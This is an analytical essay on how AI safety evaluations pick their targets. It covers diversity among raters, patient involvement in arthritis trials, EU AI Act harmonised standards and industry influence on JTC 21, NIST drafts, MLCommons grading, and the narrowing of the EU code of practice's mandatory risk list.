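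Most of these testers were experts in something other than AI. An election official can see at once that a chatbot has given the wrong deadline for registering to vote, while a machine-learning researcher might have to look it up. These exercises are therefore stronger evidence for recruiting people with relevant knowledge than for letting anyone take part.

### Who judges the answers

Testers can choose the right harm to test for and still miss it if most raters do not recognise it. Suppose one group makes up a tenth of the raters, and 80 per cent of its members consider an answer unsafe, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Only 26 per cent of all raters would then call the answer unsafe, so a majority vote would label it safe. The evaluation would count as covering the harm, but its score would not reflect the judgement of the group most likely to notice it.

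Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to study disagreements about safety. Large, varied groups of people rated the safety of the same chatbot conversations. In one part, 123 Americans rated 350 conversations. The dataset records each person's rating and details such as their age, gender and ethnicity, so researchers can see who disagreed as well as what the majority thought.

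Raters' beliefs affect their judgments, as do their backgrounds. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked Americans to judge whether texts were toxic. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. A wider range of raters can therefore bring in prejudice as well as knowledge, and won't necessarily make a test stricter. Someone still has to decide which disagreements should change the score.

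Some disagreement has nothing to do with identity. When two researchers on Rowe and colleagues' project used the same definitions to check the categories that the language model had given to 60 Reddit posts, they agreed with each other on only 72 per cent. Testers need to know how much people within each group disagree before they attribute a gap between two groups to the groups' different experiences.

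### Patients and the outcomes of medical trials

The best-documented case of outsiders changing what experts measure comes from medicine. In the early 1990s, specialists agreed on a core set of outcomes to measure in trials of treatments for rheumatoid arthritis. The set included swollen joints, pain and disability, but not fatigue. In 2002, patients joined the conference of OMERACT, an international group that develops outcome measures for rheumatology trials, and told researchers how much fatigue affected them. Four years later, the conference recommended that trials measure fatigue alongside the core set where possible, as Kirwan, Minnock and colleagues reported in *Patient Perspective* (2007).

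Rheumatologists already knew that their patients were often tired, but the patients persuaded them that fatigue was important enough to measure. In the coverage formula, the patients changed a weight. The posts about lost AI companions could likewise change the weight of a harm that only a few researchers had discussed.

De Wit, Abma and colleagues (2013), in *Involving Patient Research Partners Has a Significant Impact on Outcomes Research*, studied a decade of these conferences. They credit patients with widening the research agenda to include fatigue, sleep problems and flares of the disease. Some of the team had taken part in the conferences, and there is no comparable decade without patients to show whether researchers would have added fatigue anyway.

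Once trials measured fatigue, researchers could compare how well treatments reduced it. *Biologic Interventions for Fatigue in Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Almeida, Choy and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 32 studies of a newer class of drugs and found a small to moderate improvement in fatigue. Patients' involvement helped make fatigue a standard basis for judging a treatment, but it did not produce this improvement, because drug companies had developed the drugs to control inflammation and some trials had measured fatigue before the recommendation.

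Broader reviews find benefits from involving patients and the public in research, but they don't show how often patients identify an important outcome that researchers would have left out. Brett, Staniszewska and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the Impact of Patient and Public Involvement on Health and Social Care Research*, examined 66 studies and found that involvement often made research more relevant, though many studies reported its effects poorly. Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Patient and Public Involvement on Enrolment and Retention in Clinical Trials*, found that involvement raised the odds that people would enrol by about 16 per cent.

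*How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (Matias and Price, 2025) argues that people with direct experience can improve AI evaluations in a similar way, from choosing what to measure to interpreting the results. The comparison with patients works best for harms that people can feel and report, such as dependence on a chatbot or humiliation by one. It gives little reason to expect a public panel to identify a new route to a biological weapon, because nobody has experienced one the way a patient experiences an illness.

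Arthritis research also differs from AI evaluation in practical ways. People with rheumatoid arthritis share a diagnosis, and doctors know where to find them, while a general-purpose chatbot may harm people who have nothing in common and do not know that AI was involved. The disease changes slowly enough for a four-year debate to be useful. A developer may replace a model several times in that period, although a well-chosen target, like fatigue, can outlast any one product. Drug companies must run trials before they can sell a drug, and those trials can measure a recommended outcome. AI developers have no equivalent core set of social harms that they must all measure.

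### From naming a harm to reducing it

Participation can help people name a harm, prompt testing for it, or help reduce it, but success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. The evidence is strongest for naming harms. Lay people repeatedly describe harms that particular expert lists leave out, though many of these are more detailed versions of known harms, or are concerns that other experts have raised. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes the similarly limited claim that participatory methods are especially helpful for identifying higher-priority risks to users.

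Fewer projects reach the second stage. The community-built rubrics for AI-generated images did, but most of the listing studies only listed harms, partly because many of the harms people name develop over time. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate outputs from its second-order effects, the longer-term results of people using it. Benchmarks mostly measure the outputs. A tester can check in seconds whether a chatbot gives false medical advice, but would need to follow patients for months to learn whether it had reduced their trust in doctors. The paper recommends field tests with real users to measure such effects, but these cost far more than running a set of prompts.

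There is very little evidence for the last stage, in which naming a new harm leads to a safer model. None of the comparisons between lay and expert lists tracked whether this happened. OpenAI's improved scores for emotional reliance do not show that fewer users became dependent. Rowe and colleagues suggest that companies could ease the loss of a companion by giving notice, withdrawing models gradually and letting users export their conversations, none of which requires an evaluation.

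Public pressure can also change a product before anyone has built a test. After users protested the removal of GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI brought it back and kept it available until February 2026.

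## How standards committees decide, and who sits on them

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Providers must test these systems against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level. The Act does not specify the metrics, the thresholds or the acceptable level.

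The EU left such details to harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Companies can show compliance in other ways, but most will probably use the standard because it is easiest.

These standards do not cover frontier models themselves. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs, by their capabilities. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a separate code of practice. A firm that builds a hiring tool on one of these models must still meet the high-risk rules for the tool, but the standards for high-risk systems do not set a limit on how good a model can be at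 designing weapons.

### One standard, from request to law

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and quality management. The work went to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the two organisations had set up in 2021. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of these standards to complete the whole process, which took nearly three and a half years.

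Working groups write the text. Their members are experts appointed by national standards bodies, but they speak for themselves and their employers. They choose verbs carefully, because "shall" creates a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. The group works by consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest. One determined expert can therefore delay a clause, but the convenor, who chairs the group, judges whether the objection is serious enough to block the clause.

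CEN and CENELEC then open the draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. Each national body discusses the draft in a "mirror committee" of its own members and adopts a position. The enquiry draft, part of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists members from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October.

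| Stage | EN 18286 | Who can change or stop the text |
|---|---|---|
| Request | May 2023, revised in 2025 | The Commission chooses the subjects |
| Drafting | Until October 2025 | Experts in the working group, by sustained objection |
| Public enquiry | Draft dated October 2025 | Anyone can comment, but only national bodies vote |
| Formal vote | Closed 11 June 2026 | National bodies |
| Citation in law | 14 October 2026 | The Commission can refuse |
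| Formal objection | After citation | Member states and the European Parliament can object, and the Commission decides |

EN 18286 mostly concerns how a company organises its work. In the October 2025 draft, the clause on verification and validation, where testing belongs, takes up about one page of more than fifty. The Commission wants firmer content across the set of standards, and its approval checklist calls for reproducible tests that show compliance objectively and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

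Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, says in Corporate Europe Observatory's January 2025 investigation *Bias baked in* that standards bodies tend to specify processes rather than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. For instance, a standard might list the steps for detecting bias in recruitment software but let the supplier decide how much bias is too much. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the standards work, warned that a company could complete every step and still cause harm. For most high-risk systems, the company also assesses its own compliance.

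One annex of the draft describes how to consult affected people about their fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC label it "informative", so it offers guidance but creates no duty by itself.

### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and they tell participants in their code of conduct not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whose involvement was clear from other members' posts, and found a few more through conference profiles.

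This produced the names of 143 members. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 per cent. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society organisations. More than half of the corporate members worked for European firms, most of which had only one representative. Microsoft and IBM had four each.

The count is rough. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the membership at more than 200, so the search missed dozens of people. If there were exactly 200 members, the share from companies and consultancies could be between 39 per cent, if none of the missing people belonged to that group, and 68 per cent, if all of them did. Consultants sell their expertise, so they probably have more reason than civil servants to advertise a seat on the committee, though Corporate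 Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume that some kinds of member report their role online more than others.

In January 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that industry still had a majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, it instead cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

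Both figures could be right. A self-employed consultant may well have answered the questionnaire as an independent, while Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultancies with industry. Corporations alone made up 38 per cent of its sample, so which side has the majority could depend on how consultants are counted. Membership may also have changed. Outsiders cannot check, because the results are on a members-only platform and the Commission did not report how many people had replied.

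The Commission attached a separate reply from CEN and CENELEC, in which they gave no membership figures. The two bodies cited the public enquiry and efforts that went beyond their usual practice, such as a website for JTC 21 and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. They have also said that the committee attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation.

The membership of the national committees may matter more than JTC 21's own, because these committees decide how each country votes. Some of them publish lists of their members, so the evidence about them is firmer. Industry made up more than half of the French committee and civil society 4 per cent. In Britain, which still takes part in European standardisation, two of the 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and the list included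 more branches of the electronics company Philips than civil society organisations.

### How companies could capture a standard

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule-making process comes to serve the interests of the firms it should govern. In the account that the economist George Stigler made famous in 1971, firms tend to win because each has a lot at stake in a rule, while most members of the public have too little at stake to get involved. Standards work gives firms a further advantage, because drafting takes years and participants usually pay for their own travel and hotels.

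Staff time is the most obvious way to gain influence. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards, several of them anonymously. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work in practice and at most five wrote the text. An expert at a non-profit said it had taken nine months to get access to the documents.

A multinational can also join the standards body of every country where it has an office. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions. This looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, formerly of the European Consumer Organisation, had seen experts from different countries who worked for the same company defend each other's comments. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations.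 A delegation head must present the national committee's agreed position, but can influence that position while the committee discusses it.

The influence of experts is harder to judge, because a committee needs their knowledge. An engineer who knows what a test can measure may also know which test their employer's product would fail. The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry knowledge, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. Both points are true, but they don't resolve how a committee should respond when an expert's technical advice also suits the expert's employer.

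Companies can also shape European standards by helping to write the international standards they draw on. CEN and CENELEC have agreed to give appropriate priority to cooperation with the international bodies ISO and IEC, provided that international standards meet European needs. At the end of 2023, 35 per cent of CEN's standards were direct adoptions from ISO, and 81 per cent of CENELEC's came from IEC. More than a third of JTC 21's planned standards closely resembled international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of those international texts, and six of the editors worked for companies. Consumer groups and trade unions with a place at JTC 21 have no automatic right to one at ISO or IEC.

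Even without an international text, whoever writes the first draft has an advantage. Shrishak said that the work often began with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so companies that already had an internal policy could submit it and "set the frame". Everyone else then has to argue for changes. A company whose policy becomes the standard also has little more to do to comply.

### What would prove it

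None of this proves capture, and neither do membership shares. A company that already tests its products thoroughly might want a strict standard because its competitors would have to catch up. To prove capture, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), an investigator has to show what the public interest required, that the rule moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry's own actions caused the move. For a standard, the best evidence would be a clause in an early draft, a company's comment on it and a later version that follows the comment. These documents could show, for example, that "shall" became "should" in a testing requirement after one firm objected.

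The best-documented dispute at JTC 21 comes close to meeting this test, but the company side lost. It concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI that a Microsoft employee had edited. The same employee was JTC 21's editor for the corresponding European standard. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use the international text.

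The Commission explained that ISO used "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO meaning, a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profits. That would have changed which harms the company looked for in its evaluations and which results it could accept.

The Commission ruled on record that the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted and depart from it elsewhere. The resulting draft of EN 18286 has explicit requirements on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an annex that matches its clauses to those of the international standard. The international standard, which a company employee had edited, therefore did not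 become law unchanged.

The dispute still delayed the quality management standard by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies had welcomed or even intended such delays. The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, but *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that by April of that year CEN and CENELEC expected to finish in 2026. The EU has since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

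Companies therefore gained time, but this does not show that they caused the delay. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each should cover. A committee attempting something new could have run into these problems without anyone obstructing it. Harmonised standards had dealt with matters such as whether toys catch fire, but had never been used to show compliance with fundamental rights.

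There is equally little evidence that civil society has influenced the standards. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits the consumer organisation ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning and arguing for clear requirements. Neither account identifies a clause that changed as a result. The comments and successive drafts could settle the question, but they are working documents, which CEN and CENELEC do not allow outside the participating bodies.

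### Faster drafting and the Ombudsman's inquiry

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC gave up some of their usual process, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures. A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each draft "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, national bodies could skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

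CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the consumer, worker, environmental and small-business organisations that the EU funds to take part. But the measures weaken the stages at which those organisations have most influence. The organisations have no vote, so they depend on persuading a working group while it is still writing. Choosing drafters from people who are already active also favours employers that can spare the staff. And when national bodies skip the formal vote, a flaw found during the enquiry may remain in the published standard. EN 18286 did have a formal vote.

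By then the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was investigating a July 2025 complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission was not making the process transparent or balanced enough. The group wanted the public to see experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Commission objected that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude the companies that make AI systems, along with their expertise. This is a good reason not to copy the rule, but it does not explain why the committee could not include company experts and publish their affiliations. The Commission said it had nothing to disclose about affiliations. The members' platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs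 them, so even the officials who monitor the committee have no official record of whose interests its members represent.

The Commission and the European Ombudsman also disagreed about the law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that the ruling does not extend to drafts or minutes, since a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Ombudsman, Anjinho, replied in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had left open whether the public interest might also cover minutes and lists of participants.

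Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, as the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviewed standards before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. The inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether companies had too much influence inside JTC 21.

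Most of the set was unfinished when EN 18286 gained legal effect in October 2026. The standard on logging, which covers the records a system keeps of its own operation, was a draft in July. That autumn, a company could therefore rely on a harmonised standard for quality management, but the detailed standards on matters such as risk management were still to come.

### Open drafts in America and a consortium's grades

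The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes much more of its drafting. It released two drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, before the final version in January 2023. About 240 organisations sent some 400 sets of comments. NIST posted comments online under the senders' names, so a researcher can compare what a company or a civil rights group asked for with what changed in the next draft.

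In 2025 NIST also began piloting "zero drafts". Its staff write a preliminary text with public input, then pass it to private standards bodies to develop further. One planned text covers AI testing and evaluation. This addresses the advantage a company gains by writing the first draft, since a committee would start from a public agency's text instead of a company's policy. Companies could still rewrite the text once the private body took over.

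Commenting on a public draft does not give organisations the final say over it. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Hundreds of organisations had commented on the original text, but a change of government was enough to reopen it. The request was public, so anyone could at least see who had asked for the change and what it was.

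MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, has gone further than either JTC 21 or NIST in defining what counts as a good result. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, tests chatbots' answers in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. A working group from companies, universities and civil society chose the categories, none of which covers emotional reliance.

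The consortium grades a chatbot mainly by comparing its share of unacceptable answers with that of a reference system the consortium built from existing models. A chatbot is "Good" if its share is between half and one and a half times the reference system's. It is "Very Good" below that range, "Fair" above it up to three times the reference, and "Poor" beyond that. If 2 per cent of the reference system's answers are unacceptable, a chatbot with 2.5 per cent is "Good" and one with 4 per cent is "Fair". If the reference system's share were 4 per cent, both chatbots would be "Good".

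Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, of 0.1 per cent. The consortium based the others on how a chatbot compares with what developers have already achieved, which is easier to agree on than how many harmful answers people should tolerate. Comparison helps buyers choose between products, but it is a weaker basis for deciding whether any of them is safe enough. A working group that includes the companies under test also has an interest in the answer. However, MLCommons publishes its categories and boundaries, so outsiders can work out how other choices would change the grades, and no law presumes that a chatbot with a good grade is safe.

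### Seats, texts and the Commission's own rules

The EU pays for some seats on European standards committees. In an average year it gives ANEC €1.37 million, Small Business Standards €1.65 million, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. These sums cover all their standards work, not just AI. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation said that collecting feedback while attending the meetings is a full-time job.

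The money has had some effect. Small Business Standards convenes the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group, but ECOS mostly monitors the AI work without joining technical discussions. Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* objects that the wider consultation under the Act is not binding, so large corporations can dominate. More grants for European organisations would not change that, because those organisations still could not vote. Paying civil society groups to join national mirror committees might achieve more for the same money, particularly in a country where they hold two of 89 seats.

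Publishing committee drafts and comments would do most to settle the argument about industry capture. If CEN and CENELEC released each comment with the commenter's employer, and the client of any consultant who had one, anyone could check whether a company's objections had weakened a test. The standards bodies sell standards, so they have a reason to resist publishing full drafts, but that reason is weaker for comments and affiliations, which they do not sell. Some experts might speak less freely in public, although other members would have some reason to question an expert who will defend a clause only in private.

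The most drastic remedy is for the Commission to bypass the committees. The AI Act lets it write "common specifications" itself if standards are late or inadequate, including when they do too little to protect fundamental rights. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. In October it proposed clearer rules for using common specifications across all EU standardisation and clearer deadlines for the standards it requests (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026).

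Common specifications would give the decision to the European Commission, a public body, but it would need enough engineers to write tests as well as review them. Companies would also lobby the Commission instead of the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory itself complains that heavy lobbying weakened the AI Act while politicians were writing it. But the public has a legal right to request documents the Commission holds, including letters from lobbyists, and has no such right to comments companies make in a CEN-CENELEC working group.

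## How the European code of practice narrowed its list of mandatory risks

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks specific to what those models can do. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that gives developers one way to meet this requirement. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to satisfy the regulator another way. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

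The code's list of mandatory risks is in effect a list of evaluation targets. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses each one using evaluations and other evidence, decides whether it is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it is not. If the developer does not identify a harm as a systemic risk at the start, no later step requires a test for it. The first draft listed six risks, and the final text lists four.

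### A thousand participants and thirteen drafters

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports around 1,000 participants, including representatives of member states and observers from inside and outside Europe. They joined working groups and sent written comments, while thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. Nine of them were responsible for the part on safety and security.

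In Delgado and colleagues' terms, the drafting process was consultation on a very large scale. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Participants had 27 days, over Christmas, to comment on the second draft and 19 days to comment on the third. The chairs were also short of time, and warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they might not have got to the passages they left unchanged. The final text came out two months after its May deadline, and the Commission published no fourth draft for comment.

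### From six risks to four

The first draft required developers to base their assessments on six types of risk, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The table tracks these six, along with two groups of harms that were never compulsory, through to the final text.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
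| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Harmful manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory, if illegal | Optional list | Example to draw on |
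| Privacy | Not among the six | To consider | Optional list | Example to draw on |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Not among the six | To consider | Optional list | Example to draw on |

Only discrimination left the compulsory list entirely. The drafters merged automated research into loss of control, where developers still have to assess it. Hugging Face, the company that runs the model-sharing platform, had argued in its commentary on the first draft, *EU AI Act* (2024), that automated research was at most a factor in other risks.

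In December 2024, the drafters limited the discrimination risk to large-scale, illegal discrimination that results from a model's own tendencies, and excluded deliberate misuse. On 11 March 2025 they moved it to the optional second tier. Critics complained that the March draft had also downgraded child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Those harms had been in the second tier since December at the latest, but the March wording was weaker. Under the December draft, developers would commit to considering them, while the March draft listed them as risks "for potential consideration".

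The definition of harmful manipulation also changed, though its name did not. In March, it meant distorting people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm on a large scale, with large-scale fraud among the examples. The final definition covers distorting beliefs as well as behaviour, but it refers to targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" and no longer mentions fraud. A test of whether a model can persuade people to hand over their savings fits the March definition more clearly than the final one.

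### The drafters' argument

The chairs and vice-chairs said in March that they had sharpened the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the risks they had left out serious, but thought other laws dealt with them better. Their argument, including a point that their critics attribute to them about where rights harms arise, runs as follows:

1. The part of the Act that the code's safety chapter implements is about systemic risks, not every harm a model might cause.
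2. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It defines those capabilities as ones that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
3. A harm that much weaker models can cause just as easily is therefore not systemic, however serious it is.
4. Discrimination and many other rights harms arise in particular uses of a model, such as screening job applicants, and do not depend on its being one of the most advanced.
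5. Other parts of the Act already regulate such uses, as do the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

They concluded that the code should require developers to assess rights harms only when a particular model creates a risk that meets the definition.

The chairs held to this reading after they finished the code. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code's text, they called specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition of systemic risk. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed that threshold within a few years.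 They urged the Commission to state that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

### What the Act's negotiators and civil society replied

Later that March, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for it. They included Brando Benifei, who had led work on the Act in the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states. The eight said they had never meant the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy to be voluntary.

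They objected mainly to the third step of the argument. They argued that the Act uses capabilities to decide which models fall under the strictest rules, and that the developer of such a model must deal with every kind of systemic risk the Act names, including risks to fundamental rights. They accused the drafters of confusing the test for models with the test for risks. They also cited Recital 110, an introductory paragraph explaining the Act's purpose, which gives harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risks.

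The wording partly supports each side. In the Act's definition, "specific to the high-impact capabilities" describes the risk, not the model, which favours the drafters. EU courts also use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them. But the same definition lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can damage, and it would be odd for Recital 110 to name discrimination if the definition usually ruled it out. The eight negotiators' account of what they intended is useful evidence, but only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the meaning of a text that two institutions adopted.

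Discrimination fails the test if "specific to" means that only the most advanced models pose the risk, but it might pass if the risk only has to grow as models become more capable. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, cites research on African American English. That research found that larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against it. The finding covers one form of bias and may not hold for newer models, but it is evidence against a general claim that rights harms have nothing to do with advanced capabilities.

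The strict reading also makes it hard to justify keeping manipulation on the list. People ran manipulation campaigns long before the most advanced models existed, and Hugging Face had argued that manipulation depends too much on context to evaluate meaningfully in the model alone. The drafters could reply that a model able to tailor its persuasion to millions of people at once would be something new. That is plausible, but it relies on scale, and critics worry about discrimination for the same reason, since one biased model could be built into thousands of hiring tools.

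*Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to Virkkunen whose 16 signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, argues that risks to fundamental and children's rights arise in models as well as in the products built on them. Sexual abuse images are a good counterexample to the claim that rights harms arise only in particular uses, because an image generator that produces them does so whatever product it is part of, and a tester can detect the problem without knowing the product. The example does not show that the harm is specific to the most advanced models, since less capable image generators may produce such images too.

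### Whether other laws fill the gap

CDT's paper is most persuasive in rebutting the drafters' claim that other laws deal better with harms to rights. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, and a product can use a frontier model without counting as high-risk. Even for high-risk products, only public bodies and some private ones must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The maker of a high-risk product must manage only those risks to rights that it can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information. A company that builds a recruitment tool may be unable to remove bias that comes from the underlying model, and CDT objected that the draft required model developers to tell such companies very little about the model's training data.

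The other three laws have gaps too. Regulators decide case by case whether data protection law applies to a model itself. The Digital Services Act requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights. The Digital Markets Act covers a short list of dominant firms and requires no such assessment.

These gaps weaken the drafters' assurance that leaving discrimination out would do little harm. The code did not necessarily have to fill them, since legislators sometimes leave harms unregulated. The assurance became weaker still in July 2026, when the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems.

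The third draft included environmental risks in its optional list, so CDT overstates its case when it says the draft omitted them altogether. CDT also argues that the draft broke with an international consensus, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, which discusses bias and privacy. Under the Act, the code's drafters must take international approaches into account. But the report surveys the harms of general-purpose AI broadly and does not apply the EU's narrower definition, so a risk can be well established in the report and still fall outside the code.

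### Separate meetings for developers

Model developers had access to the drafters that most participants lacked. The Commission said the first draft drew on contributions from the public consultation and a dedicated workshop with developers, in a notice reproduced in theinternetofthings.eu's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The chairs kept holding these workshops during the drafting. On the day the chairs published the third draft, which moved discrimination to the optional list, the Commission promised developers more workshops, but said only that the chairs "plan to invite" civil society organisations and companies that build on the models to additional ones.

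Developers therefore had private sessions before the list shrank, while the extra sessions for civil society were still to come. This is good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence of its effect, since it does not show that any developer used a workshop to ask for discrimination to be removed from the list. Representatives of the member states also had separate meetings, and there was a practical reason to meet developers, who would have to carry out the measures.

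In their March notes, the drafters attributed many changes to "stakeholder feedback", including a decision to require set levels of risk only for the compulsory risks. The only change to the list itself that they attributed to feedback was restoring the name "loss of control". They said they removed discrimination because of how they read the Act and because other laws existed. They did not say in the notes which participants asked for what, so a reader cannot compare the developers' requests with the changes.

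Developers also had influence outside meetings because they could refuse to sign the code. The civil society letter expresses fear that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shorten it so that more companies would join. The letter quotes the chairs as saying they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. According to the letter, all but one of the frameworks the chairs cited failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse content.

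Hugging Face had made a similar complaint about the first draft. It thought the drafters had started from the risks that large developers already named in their own frameworks, perhaps because those companies would agree to them more readily. It thought this made it harder for people outside the industry to have their concerns recognised. Hugging Face also had its own interest, since smaller and open-source developers use its platform and might struggle with requirements designed around large companies.

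The second draft partly supports this account. One of the drafters' criteria for choosing risks was "established practice", meaning that developers, scientists or others had already shown they could assess some aspect of the risk. This criterion favours harms that already have tests. But discrimination was on the list in December, when the drafters were already using the criterion, so that alone cannot explain why they removed it three months later.

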